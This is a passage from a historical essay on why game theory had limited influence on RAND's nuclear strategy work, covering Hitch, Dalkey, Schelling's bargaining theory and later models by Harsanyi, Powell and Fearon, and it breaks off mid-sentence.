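Hitch told his audience of operations researchers that early estimates of what new military equipment would cost to produce were typically too low by a factor of between two and twenty. He then asked them to imagine an analysis that depends on ten uncertain questions, such as whether overseas bases will be available or how high enemy interceptors can fly. Suppose the analyst's best guess on each question has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the questions are independent, the chance that all ten guesses are right is

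0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. An analyst who studies only the case in which every guess is right has ignored more than 99 per cent of the possible futures. Even if each guess had a 90 per cent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35 per cent of the time.

The analyst's advice may still be right more often than 1 time in 100, because many of the errors may not change which weapon is best. But the analyst can't tell which errors matter without looking at other cases, and may have to solve the game again for each one.

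The standard remedy was to average over the possible futures, weighting them by likelihood. This requires a probability for each future and a utility for each outcome, and Hitch thought analysts seldom had reliable figures for either. Insurers can estimate the chance of rain from records, but nobody had records of nuclear wars. Assigning fixed probabilities to the choices of an enemy who was studying the same problem made even less sense.

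Because analysts had no utility figures, they often averaged something they could count, such as targets destroyed. Hitch pointed out that this can lead to reckless choices. By that measure, a weapon with an even chance of destroying the enemy twice over or failing completely is as good as one that is certain to destroy the enemy once.

Planners could still use their own judgment to supply the probabilities. Hitch called this a thin reed, and Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gave a reason to agree. In one of its examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, so no set of probabilities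 fits both choices. Ellsberg observed that many people in such situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates suggest. They lean towards minimax but don't follow it fully. If sensible people choose this way, an analyst who asks a general for the probability of a Soviet attack may get a number that doesn't describe how the general would choose.

Payoffs were at least as hard to supply. Helmer had asked in 1948 in what sense a country has a utility function. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1968) answered that even individuals never have a complete ranking of all possible alternatives, "much less" nations. Governments have several goals that partly conflict. They often learn how to compare two options only while analysing them, and may then change their original goals, but a game theorist needs the payoffs before the analysis starts.

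Wohlstetter's history of the B-36 bomber suggests that the list of possible moves can be just as uncertain. American planners conceived the aircraft shortly after the fall of France in 1940, to reach Germany with conventional bombs from distant bases if Britain fell too. Nobody at the time could have written down the game in which it would eventually be used. By the time the B-36 entered service, the Air Force expected it to carry nuclear bombs against a different enemy, past defences its designers had never considered, and it had gained four jet engines in addition to its six propeller engines.

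### Designing a better option

Hitch advised spending less effort looking for the best rule for choosing between unsatisfactory options and more on inventing a better option. Suppose System A scores 90 in one likely future and 10 in another, and System B does the reverse. If an analyst can't say which future is more likely, the minimax answer is to toss a coin, which gives an average of 50 in either case. An engineer might instead design System C, which scores 70 in both. C beats the coin toss's average in either future, and A is a better choice than C only if the first future is more than 75 per cent likely.

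Missiles that could fire from inside their silos had much the same effect on RAND's launch-timing games.

Hitch also suggested methods that required little knowledge of probabilities. If it is unclear which of two guidance systems will work better, the government can keep developing both until it knows more. An analyst can also try to show that a new system is better than the current plan even on assumptions that favour the current plan. Hitch thought that analysts were doing well if they got the direction and rough size of an effect right, and that many who claimed to have found the optimum were fooling their customers or themselves.

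Wohlstetter described the same habits. He wrote that inventing new equipment, organisations and ways of operating had been crucial in the most successful studies, which, contrary to legend, had made "little or no use of game theory". An early 1950s study of how to protect the bomber force used differential equations solvable with a slide rule, along with computer simulations and a great deal of data about aircraft, bases and costs. Wohlstetter was defending his own method, but his account agrees with O'Neill's search of the published record. It also suggests that some of RAND's strategists had never relied on game theory, so "lost confidence" is the wrong description for them.

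Wohlstetter objected to models that nobody had checked against the facts, not to mathematics itself. The economist Kenneth Boulding had proposed a model in which a country's military strength falls steadily with distance from home. Wohlstetter's calculations for a possible war in Thailand showed that the United States could deliver four times as much to the border with Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450 miles away. The main bottlenecks were ports and roads inside the region, and the long sea voyage hardly mattered.

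System C scores 70 in both futures, but the enemy could respond by creating a third, in which the system might score differently. General Kent's study of missile defence showed that designers still needed to reason about what an opponent would do next, even if they no longer expected a complete solution.

### Dalkey's case for a second look

Dalkey thought the pessimism was premature. He began with a simple table that analysts had used to argue that nuclear strategy was hopeless. In the table, two sides, Blue and Red, are at war, and each can aim its missiles mainly at the other's weapons or mainly at its cities. Neither can destroy enough of the other's weapons to save its own cities.

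| | Red attacks weapons | Red attacks cities |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks weapons | Roughly even | Blue ruined, Red wins |
| Blue attacks cities | Blue wins, Red ruined | Both ruined |

If Red attacks weapons, Blue does better by attacking cities. If Red attacks cities, Blue is ruined either way and might as well attack cities too. Attacking cities therefore dominates attacking weapons: it is never worse and sometimes better. The same is true for Red, so both attack cities and both are ruined. Some analysts concluded that nuclear war was irrational and therefore unlikely, and others that it would destroy both sides. Neither conclusion helps a planner decide what to do if deterrence fails.

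The argument is weaker than it looks, because a side facing ruin gains nothing by destroying the other's cities. If Red attacks cities and Blue attacks only weapons, neither can do better by switching alone, so this lopsided outcome is a Nash equilibrium too.

Dalkey objected to something else. The table treats all damage below ruin as much the same, whereas a government that has nearly reached the limit should care far more about losing another city than it did at the start. Dalkey, in *Solvable Nuclear War Models*, turned this "assumption of increasing concern" into a formula. Let *D*₍B₎ be the number of targets Blue loses, *D*₍R₎ the number Red loses, and 100 the level at which losses become catastrophic. In his main example, Blue's payoff is

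*D*₍R₎ − *D*₍B₎ − 1000/(100 − *D*₍B₎) + 10.

The fraction is small at first but grows without limit as Blue's losses approach 100, and once they reach 100 the payoff is minus infinity. The final 10 serves only to make the payoff zero when neither side loses anything. Blue would at first trade one of its own targets for about one of Red's, but after losing 88 it would want nearly eight in exchange.

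In a game Dalkey analysed, each side has 150 missiles. A missile aimed at a city target always destroys it, and one aimed at an enemy missile has a 20 per cent chance of destroying it. Dalkey found an equilibrium in which each side aims three eighths of its force at the other's missiles and the rest at cities. Each side loses 87 city targets, which is terrible but below the critical level. If both aimed everything at cities, each would take 150 hits.

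When Blue moves a missile from Red's cities to Red's weapons, it gives up one Red target for a 20 per cent chance of destroying a Red missile. That missile had a five-in-eight chance of being aimed at a Blue city, so the switch saves Blue about an eighth of a target on average. It is worth making only when Blue values one of its own targets as much as eight of Red's, which happens when Blue has lost about 88 targets.

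### How much depends on the payoff function?

This result depends almost entirely on the formula. Without the fraction, the game becomes zero-sum, each missile is more valuable against cities than against weapons, and both sides use their entire force against cities. If the fraction stays but its 1000 becomes 100, each side aims only about 32 per cent of its force at weapons and loses about 96 targets. If it becomes 10,000, each side aims about 51 per cent at weapons and loses about 67 targets. Dalkey called his starting conditions more or less arbitrary, and he had no measurements of Soviet or American preferences to help him choose among these numbers.

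Much of the encouraging result also follows from the formula itself. The formula treats losing 100 targets as infinitely bad, so any equilibrium with a finite payoff must keep losses below 100. The formula doesn't guarantee that such an equilibrium exists, but Dalkey showed that one does when each side has some ability to destroy the other's missiles.

Mutual destruction is still an equilibrium, though, alongside the more restrained one. By Dalkey's equations, if Red aims more than about 83 per cent of its missiles at cities, Blue's losses pass 100 whatever Blue does. Blue then has no reason to hold back, and neither does Red if Blue acts the same way. This equilibrium is fragile, since neither side would lose anything by departing from it, but Blue still has to guess which of the two Red has in mind.

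Dalkey acknowledged most of these problems. He considered the opposite assumption, decreasing concern, under which a nearly ruined government no longer cares much about losing a few more targets. He admitted that, stated in words, this made as much sense as increasing concern, and that he could not show from the literature which one described Soviet values. He rejected it mainly because it would lead both sides to prefer outcomes with more damage to each, which seemed irrational in a war. This reasoning comes close to choosing the payoffs according to the results they produce.

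Dalkey's model is therefore only a partial answer to the pessimists. He showed that mutual ruin does not follow from the logic of nuclear war alone, since a plausible change to the payoffs allows another possibility, but he did not show that this possibility was the real one.

He had a more practical answer to the problem of computation. RAND was building three linked programs, the simplest of which was an abstract war game. In early tests, a computer took two minutes to run a game with 160 strategies on each side, about 25,000 cases, and remove the dominated strategies, never leaving more than six on either side. An intermediate simulation would then add times and places, and a detailed planning program would match weapons to targets and allow for factors such as flight times and refuelling. The game no longer had to give the final answer, only to find strategies worth examining. Simulation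 could show whether details left out of the game spoiled a strategy, but not whether the payoffs were right.

### Programming and systems analysis

RAND's analysts also had other things to do. In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig formulated linear programming, a method for making some total as large or small as possible when each constraint is a simple sum. He soon found an efficient procedure for solving such problems, the simplex algorithm. The bomber game turns out to be one of them. The commander wants to choose *p*, the probability of flying north, so as to make *v* as large as possible, subject to

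20*p* + 80(1 − *p*) ≥ *v*,

100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) ≥ *v*,

and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1. The answer is *p* = 1/3 and *v* = 60, as before. Analysts can rewrite every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many strategies in this form.

Mathematicians hardly had to change subject to move from games to programming. In Weintraub's account of Erickson's history, zero-sum games survived as a special case of optimisation theory, while interest in programming quickly overshadowed interest in games. The military also had reasons to prefer programming. Post-war budgets forced it to choose among programmes, and planners used the new methods to work out what the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49 required. An airlift planner could find out how many tons an aircraft carried, and that figure didn't depend on whether an opponent had guessed the plan.

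Programming was much less useful for games with several players, and these fell out of favour. They were the games that dealt with coalitions and trust, which matter most in politics. The mathematicians' tastes also mattered. Weintraub describes how mathematicians at RAND began to follow the internal logic of their discipline alongside the military agenda. Blackwell, for example, would change a military problem until the mathematics became interesting.

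Systems analysis took up still more of RAND's attention, and by the 1960s it dominated. It too had some of the problems that Hitch had described. Hounshell reports that RAND's first large study, of how to bomb the Soviet Union, compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. He also reports that systems analysts repeatedly faced what they called the "specification problem", which was that they did not know exactly what to maximise. Unknown payoffs did not stop RAND from doing systems analysis, so they can't be the whole reason it turned away from game theory.

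A more likely explanation is that systems analysts could reach useful conclusions with incomplete information. They could show that one way of basing bombers was better than another under every assumption they tried, without specifying how much the country valued each outcome. By contrast, a game theorist who doesn't know how the enemy ranks two outcomes may be unable to say what either side will do. Simulation had a similar advantage, since analysts could run a detailed model without solving it. Dalkey estimated in *Simulation of Military Conflict* (1967) that American analysts had carried out 200 to 300 major simulation projects in the previous three years.

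Programming and systems analysis were both under way in the late 1940s, when hopes for game theory were still high and more than a decade before Hitch's talk. The timing suggests that these rivals did more than take in disappointed game theorists. They drew people and money away while the theory was young, and its technical failures then gave those people little reason to return. The surviving accounts don't show how much further more support would have advanced the mathematics of non-zero-sum games, but more mathematicians could not have told RAND what Soviet leaders wanted.

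Some analysts kept using payoff tables but stopped looking for formal solutions. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in March 1959, describes a small game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept the response or punish it. Punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg used the table to ask how the threatener could make the threat plausible enough to work.

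## What did Schelling's bargaining theory offer instead?

Nuclear threats are hard to believe for the reason Ellsberg gave in his lecture on blackmail. Thomas Schelling, who spent 1958–59 on RAND's staff, was working on the same problem. According to *Some Like it Cold* (Sent 2006), his experience negotiating foreign aid and trade in Europe under the Marshall Plan led him to see war as an especially violent form of bargaining.

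In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) wrote that game theory had been extremely helpful for formulating problems and clarifying concepts, but that its promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled". He blamed social scientists rather than the mathematics, because he thought they had been too willing to treat strategy as if it were only a branch of mathematics. He wanted to reorient the theory towards games in which the players have both conflicting and common interests.

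### Games with mixed motives

Schelling arranged games on a scale from zero-sum games to games of pure coordination. In one coordination game, a couple who lose each other in a department store have to guess where to meet. Wars, strikes and arms races fall between these extremes, and Schelling called them "mixed-motive" games.

In a zero-sum game, a player who follows a minimax strategy can ignore who the opponent is. The two allied squadrons choosing an airfield have to consider each other, because each needs the other to guess its choice correctly, and their payoffs don't determine whether to go east or west. But one airfield may be larger, or they may have met at one of them last month, and either fact could settle the choice.

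Theorists usually strip out such details. Schelling agreed that this does no harm in chess, where the look of the pieces makes no difference. In a mixed-motive game, though, players can use the details to settle on the same outcome, so a theory that discards them may predict worse results than ordinary people achieve. A mathematician cannot deduce which hints another person will take, any more than prove that a joke is funny, so Schelling concluded that part of the theory had to be experimental.

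### Focal points

A focal point is an outcome that players converge on because each expects the other to find it obvious. Schelling looked for focal points by giving people small puzzles in which they won a prize only if their answers matched a partner's. They could not communicate. These are some of the results:

| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
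| Tick one of 16 squares in a grid | Top left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Name any sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

Two of Schelling's respondents, picked at random, would both have ticked the top left corner about one time in three, whereas two people ticking squares at random would match one time in 16. Asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called the sample unscientific and noted that respondents might have chosen the station because he had found them in New Haven.

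He then gave the players conflicting interests, as in the squadrons' problem. If both named heads, the first player got $3 and the second $2. If both named tails, the prizes were reversed, and if they differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 first players and 15 of the 22 second players named heads. With random pairing, the first players would average $1.66 and the second players $1.25. Both would average $1.25 by tossing coins, so the focal point helped only the first players. But a second player still did better by naming heads, for an average of $1.45, than by naming tails, for an average of 82 cents.

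Another puzzle concerned $16 that one person had lost and another had found. The owner offered a reward of $2, and the finder wanted half the money. A mediator suggested to both of them that the reward be $5, then left. The two then had to write down their claims separately. All 15 respondents accepted the mediator's figure.

Schelling thought that focal points also affect bargaining in which people can talk. When a buyer and a seller would both accept any price between 400 and 600 dollars, each knows that the other could be pushed further. They need a price that either can concede to without seeming ready to concede more. This offers another explanation for Flood's finding that bargainers split the difference. They may choose the midpoint because it is conspicuous, whether or not they think it fair.

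Schelling explained the limits that enemies observe in war in the same way. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, and the agreement was largely tacit. "No gas" is a simpler rule than one allowing some gas, which would have to specify how much, where and against whom. In Korea, both sides could recognise a river, a parallel of latitude and the difference between atomic and other weapons as limits. He argued that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because an enemy can't tell a slightly larger attack from the beginning of an unlimited one.

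The puzzles are better evidence for Schelling's theory than the wars are, because a conspicuous line on a map is easy to find once the armies have stopped at it, and Korea had at least three. Schelling wrote that the fact that these wars had stayed limited was more persuasive than his analysis, which suggested where to look for limits but not how likely enemies were to find them.

### Giving up options

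A commitment is a step that binds a player to a later action and so changes what others expect. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000. If he paid even one dollar more, he would lose the bet and spend over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away instead. If the seller would rather sell for $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it at that price.

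The trick works because the seller can see that the buyer has made his own position worse. Schelling argued more generally that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. Union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation may lose the power to accept a low offer, and the employer then has to take that into account. Similarly, one of the two squadrons could announce over the radio that it is flying east and that its receiver is broken. Its ally can't argue, and does better by flying east too than by missing the meeting.

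Commitment can also go wrong. The seller could pay the third person to cancel the bet. Or the seller might already have made a similar bet not to accept less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale, although both would have gained from one. Schelling recognised that two sides who commit themselves at the same time, each unaware of the other's commitment, can end up in a deadlock that neither wanted, which would be catastrophic with nuclear weapons.

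### Threats that leave something to chance

No government could easily convince another that it would start a nuclear war over a minor provocation. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war. Suppose an aggressor stands to gain 10 from some move and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that the move leads to war with probability *p*. The move is not worth making if

10(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* < 0,

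which is true once *p* exceeds 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent.

Threatening a small risk of war is also safer for the side making the threat than threatening certain war. Suppose the defender gains 10 if the threat works, loses 1,000 in a war, and faces a one-in-five chance that the threat fails because of a misunderstanding. If failure always meant war, the threat would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −192, on average. If failure brought only a 1 per cent chance of war, it would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 6.

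But the defender cannot simply announce a 1 per cent chance of war. If the defender will still have the choice when the time comes, the aggressor can expect the defender to choose peace. The final decision therefore has to be partly outside the defender's control. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him, but he can start rocking the boat so that it might tip over. In the same way, he argued, a limited war is dangerous because false alarms, panic or misjudgment could turn it into a general one. Troops too few to win a battle in Europe could still deter an attack, because fighting them would risk a general war.

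A threat meant to stop an enemy from doing something creates this risk only if the enemy does it. A threat meant to force the enemy to act, such as by withdrawing from a country, may have to create the risk straight away and maintain it until the enemy gives in. If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent each week, it reaches 23 per cent over half a year.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure *p*. If the defender's manoeuvres create a 5 per cent chance of war but the aggressor thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent, the aggressor goes ahead and both sides face the 5 per cent risk.

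### The fear of surprise attack

Schelling's most mathematical work was on surprise attack. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to shoot out of the same fear. Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could build on each other between two rational players. He gave each side these payoffs:

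| | Other side attacks | Other side waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wait | −0.5 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. Suppose there is a known probability *p* that the other side will attack without good reason, through madness or by mistake, and that it will otherwise wait. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p*, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *p*), so waiting is better as long as *p* is below 1/2.

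At *p* = 0.2 for both sides, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. Each side sees that the other also prefers to wait, so neither has anything further to fear. At *p* = 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. If even one side faces a danger that large, it attacks, and the other side attacks too because it expects this. In this model, the original danger either is enough to cause a war or has no effect on what the two sides choose, so fears do not build up gradually.

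To get the spiral, Schelling had to add something that responds by degrees, such as the burglar's nervousness or, between countries, a fallible warning system. A radar crew that is quicker to treat a blip as an attack will miss fewer real attacks, but it is also more likely to start a war over a false alarm, such as a flock of seagulls. If one side makes its system more sensitive, the other has more to fear and may do the same.

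Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent, because 2 + ½ × 4 = 4. If each side responds to nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 20 per cent. If each responds in full, the chances keep rising. Schelling's own model lets the two sides respond differently, and it is stable when the product of their rates of response is less than 1.

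Both sides would be safer if they made their warning systems less sensitive. In the symmetric version of the model, they would do best with no warning systems. But neither could check how the other would interpret a blip in an emergency, so Schelling doubted that they could enforce an agreement to reduce sensitivity. He suggested that the richer side might even gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

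### Protecting the forces that retaliate

A more practical remedy was to make a first strike pointless. If each side's weapons can survive an attack, neither gains much by going first, and neither has to react to an ambiguous signal within minutes. Schelling therefore measured forces by how much would survive an attack. By this measure, 200 safe bombers are worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

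Some of his conclusions went against ordinary ideas of disarmament. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If it starts with 200, an enemy has to fire about 200 to leave it with only 100. With 400, the enemy needs about 800, and with 800, about 2,400. A treaty that allows each side 800 missiles is therefore safer, in this respect, than one that allows 200, because only cheating on an enormous scale would matter. Schelling also thought that Americans should look for ways to detect Soviet missile submarines while hoping that no such ways existed, since a government that knows its weapons are safe has less reason to use them early.

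Wohlstetter and his colleagues had already studied how to protect American bombers. Schelling added a clear reason to want the enemy's retaliatory weapons to be safe as well. This conclusion holds for any payoffs in which both sides prefer peace to a successful first strike.

The rest of the book is formal to varying degrees. O'Neill calls the surprise-attack model the first significant game model in international relations, though an elementary one that other authors did not take up for many years. For threats, Schelling worked out the smallest risk that would deter an opponent, but he assumed a probability that the threat would fail and did not calculate an equilibrium. His accounts of commitment and limited war are mostly arguments from examples, and he invented the payoffs throughout. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) quotes a review by Anatol Rapoport,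 who judged that the book did not contribute to game theory as a game theorist understands it. He thought its contribution was to link game theory's concepts with others that could make the theory's advice more definite.

### Acting out a crisis

RAND's Social Science Division developed another informal method. In the mid-1950s, the division and RAND's mathematicians each designed a "Cold War Game" in which people played the parts of governments. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of the two games, describes the mathematicians' version as a failure because they could not turn human behaviour into usable numbers for their tables. Their players also readily used nuclear weapons. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both.

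The social scientists aimed for realism and left the players freer to choose their moves. No one in their game ever used a nuclear weapon. W.P. Davison later wrote that the players felt a "crushing responsibility" and sometimes found it exhausting. Players who had called for bold policies in print and criticised Western leaders as timid became just as cautious when they had to make the decisions. Some judged real governments differently afterwards.

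*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference between the two games to the emotions that a realistic game arouses. This is plausible, but the games also had different rules and different players, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Later games at RAND give another reason for caution. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) reported on three games about crises in Europe and found that a game's design could dictate how fast a conflict escalated and how much effect a threat had. In the first game, 17 people took part over two afternoons, and the five-person teams had too little time to agree on a single plan. Olaf Helmer and Ellsberg were among the players in the series.

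Averch and Lavin did not think such games could predict crises. Players cannot reproduce the emotions of a real emergency and lack the knowledge and experience of the officials they represent. But the games did raise questions for other kinds of research and reveal political constraints that an analyst working alone might have missed.

Schelling ran games too, including several in 1961 on a crisis over Berlin. The players included Henry Kissinger and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Sent reports that despite his provocative scenarios, Schelling could not get either side to start a war or seriously consider using nuclear weapons. This agrees with what Davison saw. It is hard to say what it implies for Schelling's theory. The players may have been cautious because even a small risk of nuclear war deterred them, as he argued. But officials who will not consider using nuclear weapons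 may also struggle to make a nuclear threat believable.

### Arms control and Vietnam

Schelling's ideas were popular, but that is weak evidence of influence, as the myth about game theory and nuclear strategy showed. Field finds that his writing gave general support to deterrence and arms control, but that his influence on the strategic debates of the 1950s is hard to find. In 1961 he published *Strategy and Arms Control* with Morton Halperin. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 fits his reasoning, because defending cities weakens the other side's ability to retaliate. However, McNamara's case for a treaty rested on General Kent's estimate that the United States would have to outspend the Soviet Union. Schelling's contribution to arms control was probably to explain why two enemies could both want their weapons to be safe, and it is difficult to trace that explanation to any single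 decision.

Sent argues that Schelling played a crucial part in formulating the strategies of "controlled escalation" and "punitive bombing" in the Vietnam War. John McNaughton, who became a senior Pentagon official, had worked with Schelling on the Marshall Plan and played in the Berlin games. Schelling's ideas could therefore have reached the planners, but this doesn't show that the planners chose the bombing because of them.

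For such a strategy to work, North Vietnam's leaders had to read each raid as a warning of worse to come, and each pause as an offer. The evidence that they did so is poor, as the political scientist Wallace Thies argued in a 1980 study of American coercion in Vietnam. Schelling's own theory suggests one reason. He had written that an enemy can recognise a difference in kind, such as sending aircraft but no soldiers, much more easily than a difference in degree. A bombing campaign that grows a little each month contains few differences in kind. A player can misread an opponent's moves even when he can see the whole payoff table, as Williams did with Alchian's defections.

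Schelling's theory explained well what a signal would have to achieve, but it gave officials no reliable way to tell whether the enemy had understood the signal.

### Does self-interest favour striking first?

Field makes a deeper objection. He argues that if governments are rational and care only about themselves, standard game theory recommends a surprise attack. In his view the nuclear confrontation was a prisoner's dilemma, with a first strike as defection. According to Field, von Neumann saw it this way and favoured attacking the Soviet Union at once. Since neither side attacked in four decades, Field concludes that deterrence worked because people are not the selfish calculators of the theory. (O'Neill's finding that von Neumann avoided game concepts when thinking about international affairs makes it doubtful that he got this advice from game theory.)

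Field's argument depends on the payoffs and on how likely an attacker is to escape retaliation. In Schelling's table, a side that expects the other to wait prefers to wait as well, so peace is an equilibrium even between selfish players. Field replies that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma whenever an attacker has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate. But if a first strike that escapes retaliation is 10 better than peace, and one that provokes it is 1,000 worse, a selfish government should attack only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of escaping retaliation.

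The enemy's will to retaliate is a bigger problem. Once a country is in ruins, retaliating gains it nothing, so a purely selfish and rational government would not do it. An attacker who was certain of this could strike safely. Schelling would answer that no attacker can be certain, because commanders may be angry or orders may already have gone out. By the same figures, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is about enough to deter an attack. But this answer concedes part of Field's point, because the attacker is then afraid that the victim will be less than perfectly rational or not fully in control. Deterrence between selfish governments is possible on Schelling's assumptions, and it is safer if neither is completely sure that the other will act as the theory predicts.

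### The preface of 1980

In a new preface to Harvard University Press's 1980 reissue of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that the book was "mostly all right". The praise he valued most had come from John Strachey, a former British defence minister and Marxist economist. Strachey had known that enemies could have some interests in common, but he had thought of these as separate from the conflict. He learned from the book that a single situation could involve both conflict and common interests.

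Schelling had also hoped game theorists would turn to applications in economics, sociology, political science and law, but he now thought this hope had been mistaken. With a few exceptions, such as Howard Raiffa and Martin Shubik, they had stayed "at the mathematical frontier". Journals for policymakers used words like "payoffs" but made little explicit use of even the most elementary theory. A few years earlier, Schelling had put some two-by-two tables into an article on arms control to show how American and Soviet attitudes to particular weapons might differ. The editor made him remove them for fear of intimidating readers.

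## Did later game theory do better?

O'Neill thought RAND had been too early. He considered the mathematics best suited to international conflict still fairly new in 1990, and called the game models of the previous few years a first flowering. Later theorists solved many of the mathematical problems that had stopped RAND, but their clearest practical successes came in auctions, organ exchange and patrol schedules.

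### When players don't know each other's payoffs

A game has incomplete information when the players do not know one another's payoffs or capabilities, as in nearly every conflict RAND cared about. To predict the enemy's choice, you have to guess its payoffs, its guess about yours, its guess about your guess, and so on without end.

Harsanyi (1967) found a way round this in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*. In his model, each player has several possible types, one for each set of payoffs or capabilities it might have. Chance draws the types from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and each player sees only its own type. The theorist then looks for a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which every type has its own strategy.

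Suppose a challenger is thinking of seizing an island. It gains 10 if the defender gives way and loses 20 if the defender fights. One defender in five is tough and will fight, and the rest are weak and will give way. If the challenger knows only this, it seizes the island, because its expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Now suppose the defender can mobilise its army before the challenger acts. Tough defenders always mobilise, since they expect to fight. If weak defenders never mobilised, an army would be proof of toughness, and every weak defender would want to bluff. If they always did, the challenger would learn nothing from seeing an army. In equilibrium, half of the weak defenders mobilise. Out of ten defenders, two tough ones and four weak ones then have armies, so a challenger who sees an army is facing a tough defender one time in three. At those odds, the challenger's average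 payoff from seizing the island is exactly 0, so it is willing to randomise. If a weak defender loses 2 by mobilising and 10 by giving up the island, the challenger seizes the island 80 per cent of the time when it sees an army, which makes weak defenders indifferent between bluffing and not mobilising. War breaks out in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent when nobody can mobilise.

Schelling had explained what makes a threat believable. With Harsanyi's method, a theorist can calculate how far to believe it, but someone still has to supply the starting probability, such as one in five.

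### Research for the arms control agency

In the mid-1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid many of the leading theorists to study negotiations. Harsanyi was one of them, working through Mathematica, a Princeton consultancy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* later collected five papers that Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote under this programme between 1965 and 1968. The three men studied how a player should use secret knowledge in a long series of encounters, when each use may reveal it.

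For example, suppose a government can test a weapon at only one of two sites, and its rival has no idea which. Each month the government sends a convoy to one site and the rival watches one. A test succeeds only if the convoy goes to the right site and the rival isn't watching it. The rival later learns where the convoy went, but not whether a test took place.

A government that goes straight to the right site succeeds half the time in the first month. But the convoy has given the site away, and the rival can watch it from then on. A government that tosses a coin each month reveals nothing, and succeeds one time in four for as long as the contest lasts. After two months the plans are level, with half a test each on average, and then the coin pulls ahead. In a long contest no plan does appreciably better than acting as if one didn't know the secret. (If there is a known last month, the government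 can safely use what it knows then.)

These papers founded a branch of mathematics, but O'Neill judges them too technical to have influenced political scientists, who took up the approach again only in the late 1980s. The agency had wanted help with arms talks. It got good theory that few practitioners could use, much as the Air Force had from the duels.

### Powell on brinkmanship

Schelling had described a nuclear crisis as a competition in taking risks. In the late 1980s the political scientist Robert Powell turned this into a set of games in which neither side knows how much risk the other will accept.

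Strategists had used the word "resolve" loosely. O'Neill credits Powell's models with justifying a definition of it as a ratio of differences in utility. In a simple version, let winning be worth 10, backing down −10 and disaster −1,000. A step that brings disaster with probability *r*, and otherwise wins, is better than backing down if

10(1 − *r*) − 1000*r* > −10,

or *r* < 20/1,010, which is about 2 per cent. The country's resolve is this largest acceptable risk.

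Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) showed that the side with more resolve may not win, because each side acts on what it believes about the other. A country that would accept a 3 per cent risk may back down against one that would accept only 2 per cent if it believes its opponent is a fanatic. Powell also found that correcting misperceptions can make a crisis less stable.

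*Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, 1999) describes Powell's correction to Schelling's theory of surprise attack. In Schelling's model, two frightened opponents could attack or wait, but neither could end the crisis by surrendering what was at stake. When Powell added that option, nuclear war could happen only by accident. Roughly, a government that thinks war is about to start would rather give up the stakes than fight, even if it could strike first. This assumes that conceding ends the danger, which a frightened government might doubt. But the correction shows how much a model's conclusions can depend on one missing option. RAND's 1959 report on nuclear war had left the payoff for an American surrender blank.

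Later game theory still needed numbers. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models a conventional war that might escalate by accident. Allowing for that danger may mean that a country should spend more on conventional forces, or less. A defence ministry would need good estimates to know which, and Hitch's objection in 1960 was that nobody had such estimates.

### Why don't enemies settle?

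In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon began by asking why governments fight wars that harm both sides instead of agreeing beforehand to roughly the settlement that fighting would produce.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*₍A₎ and *c*₍B₎, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

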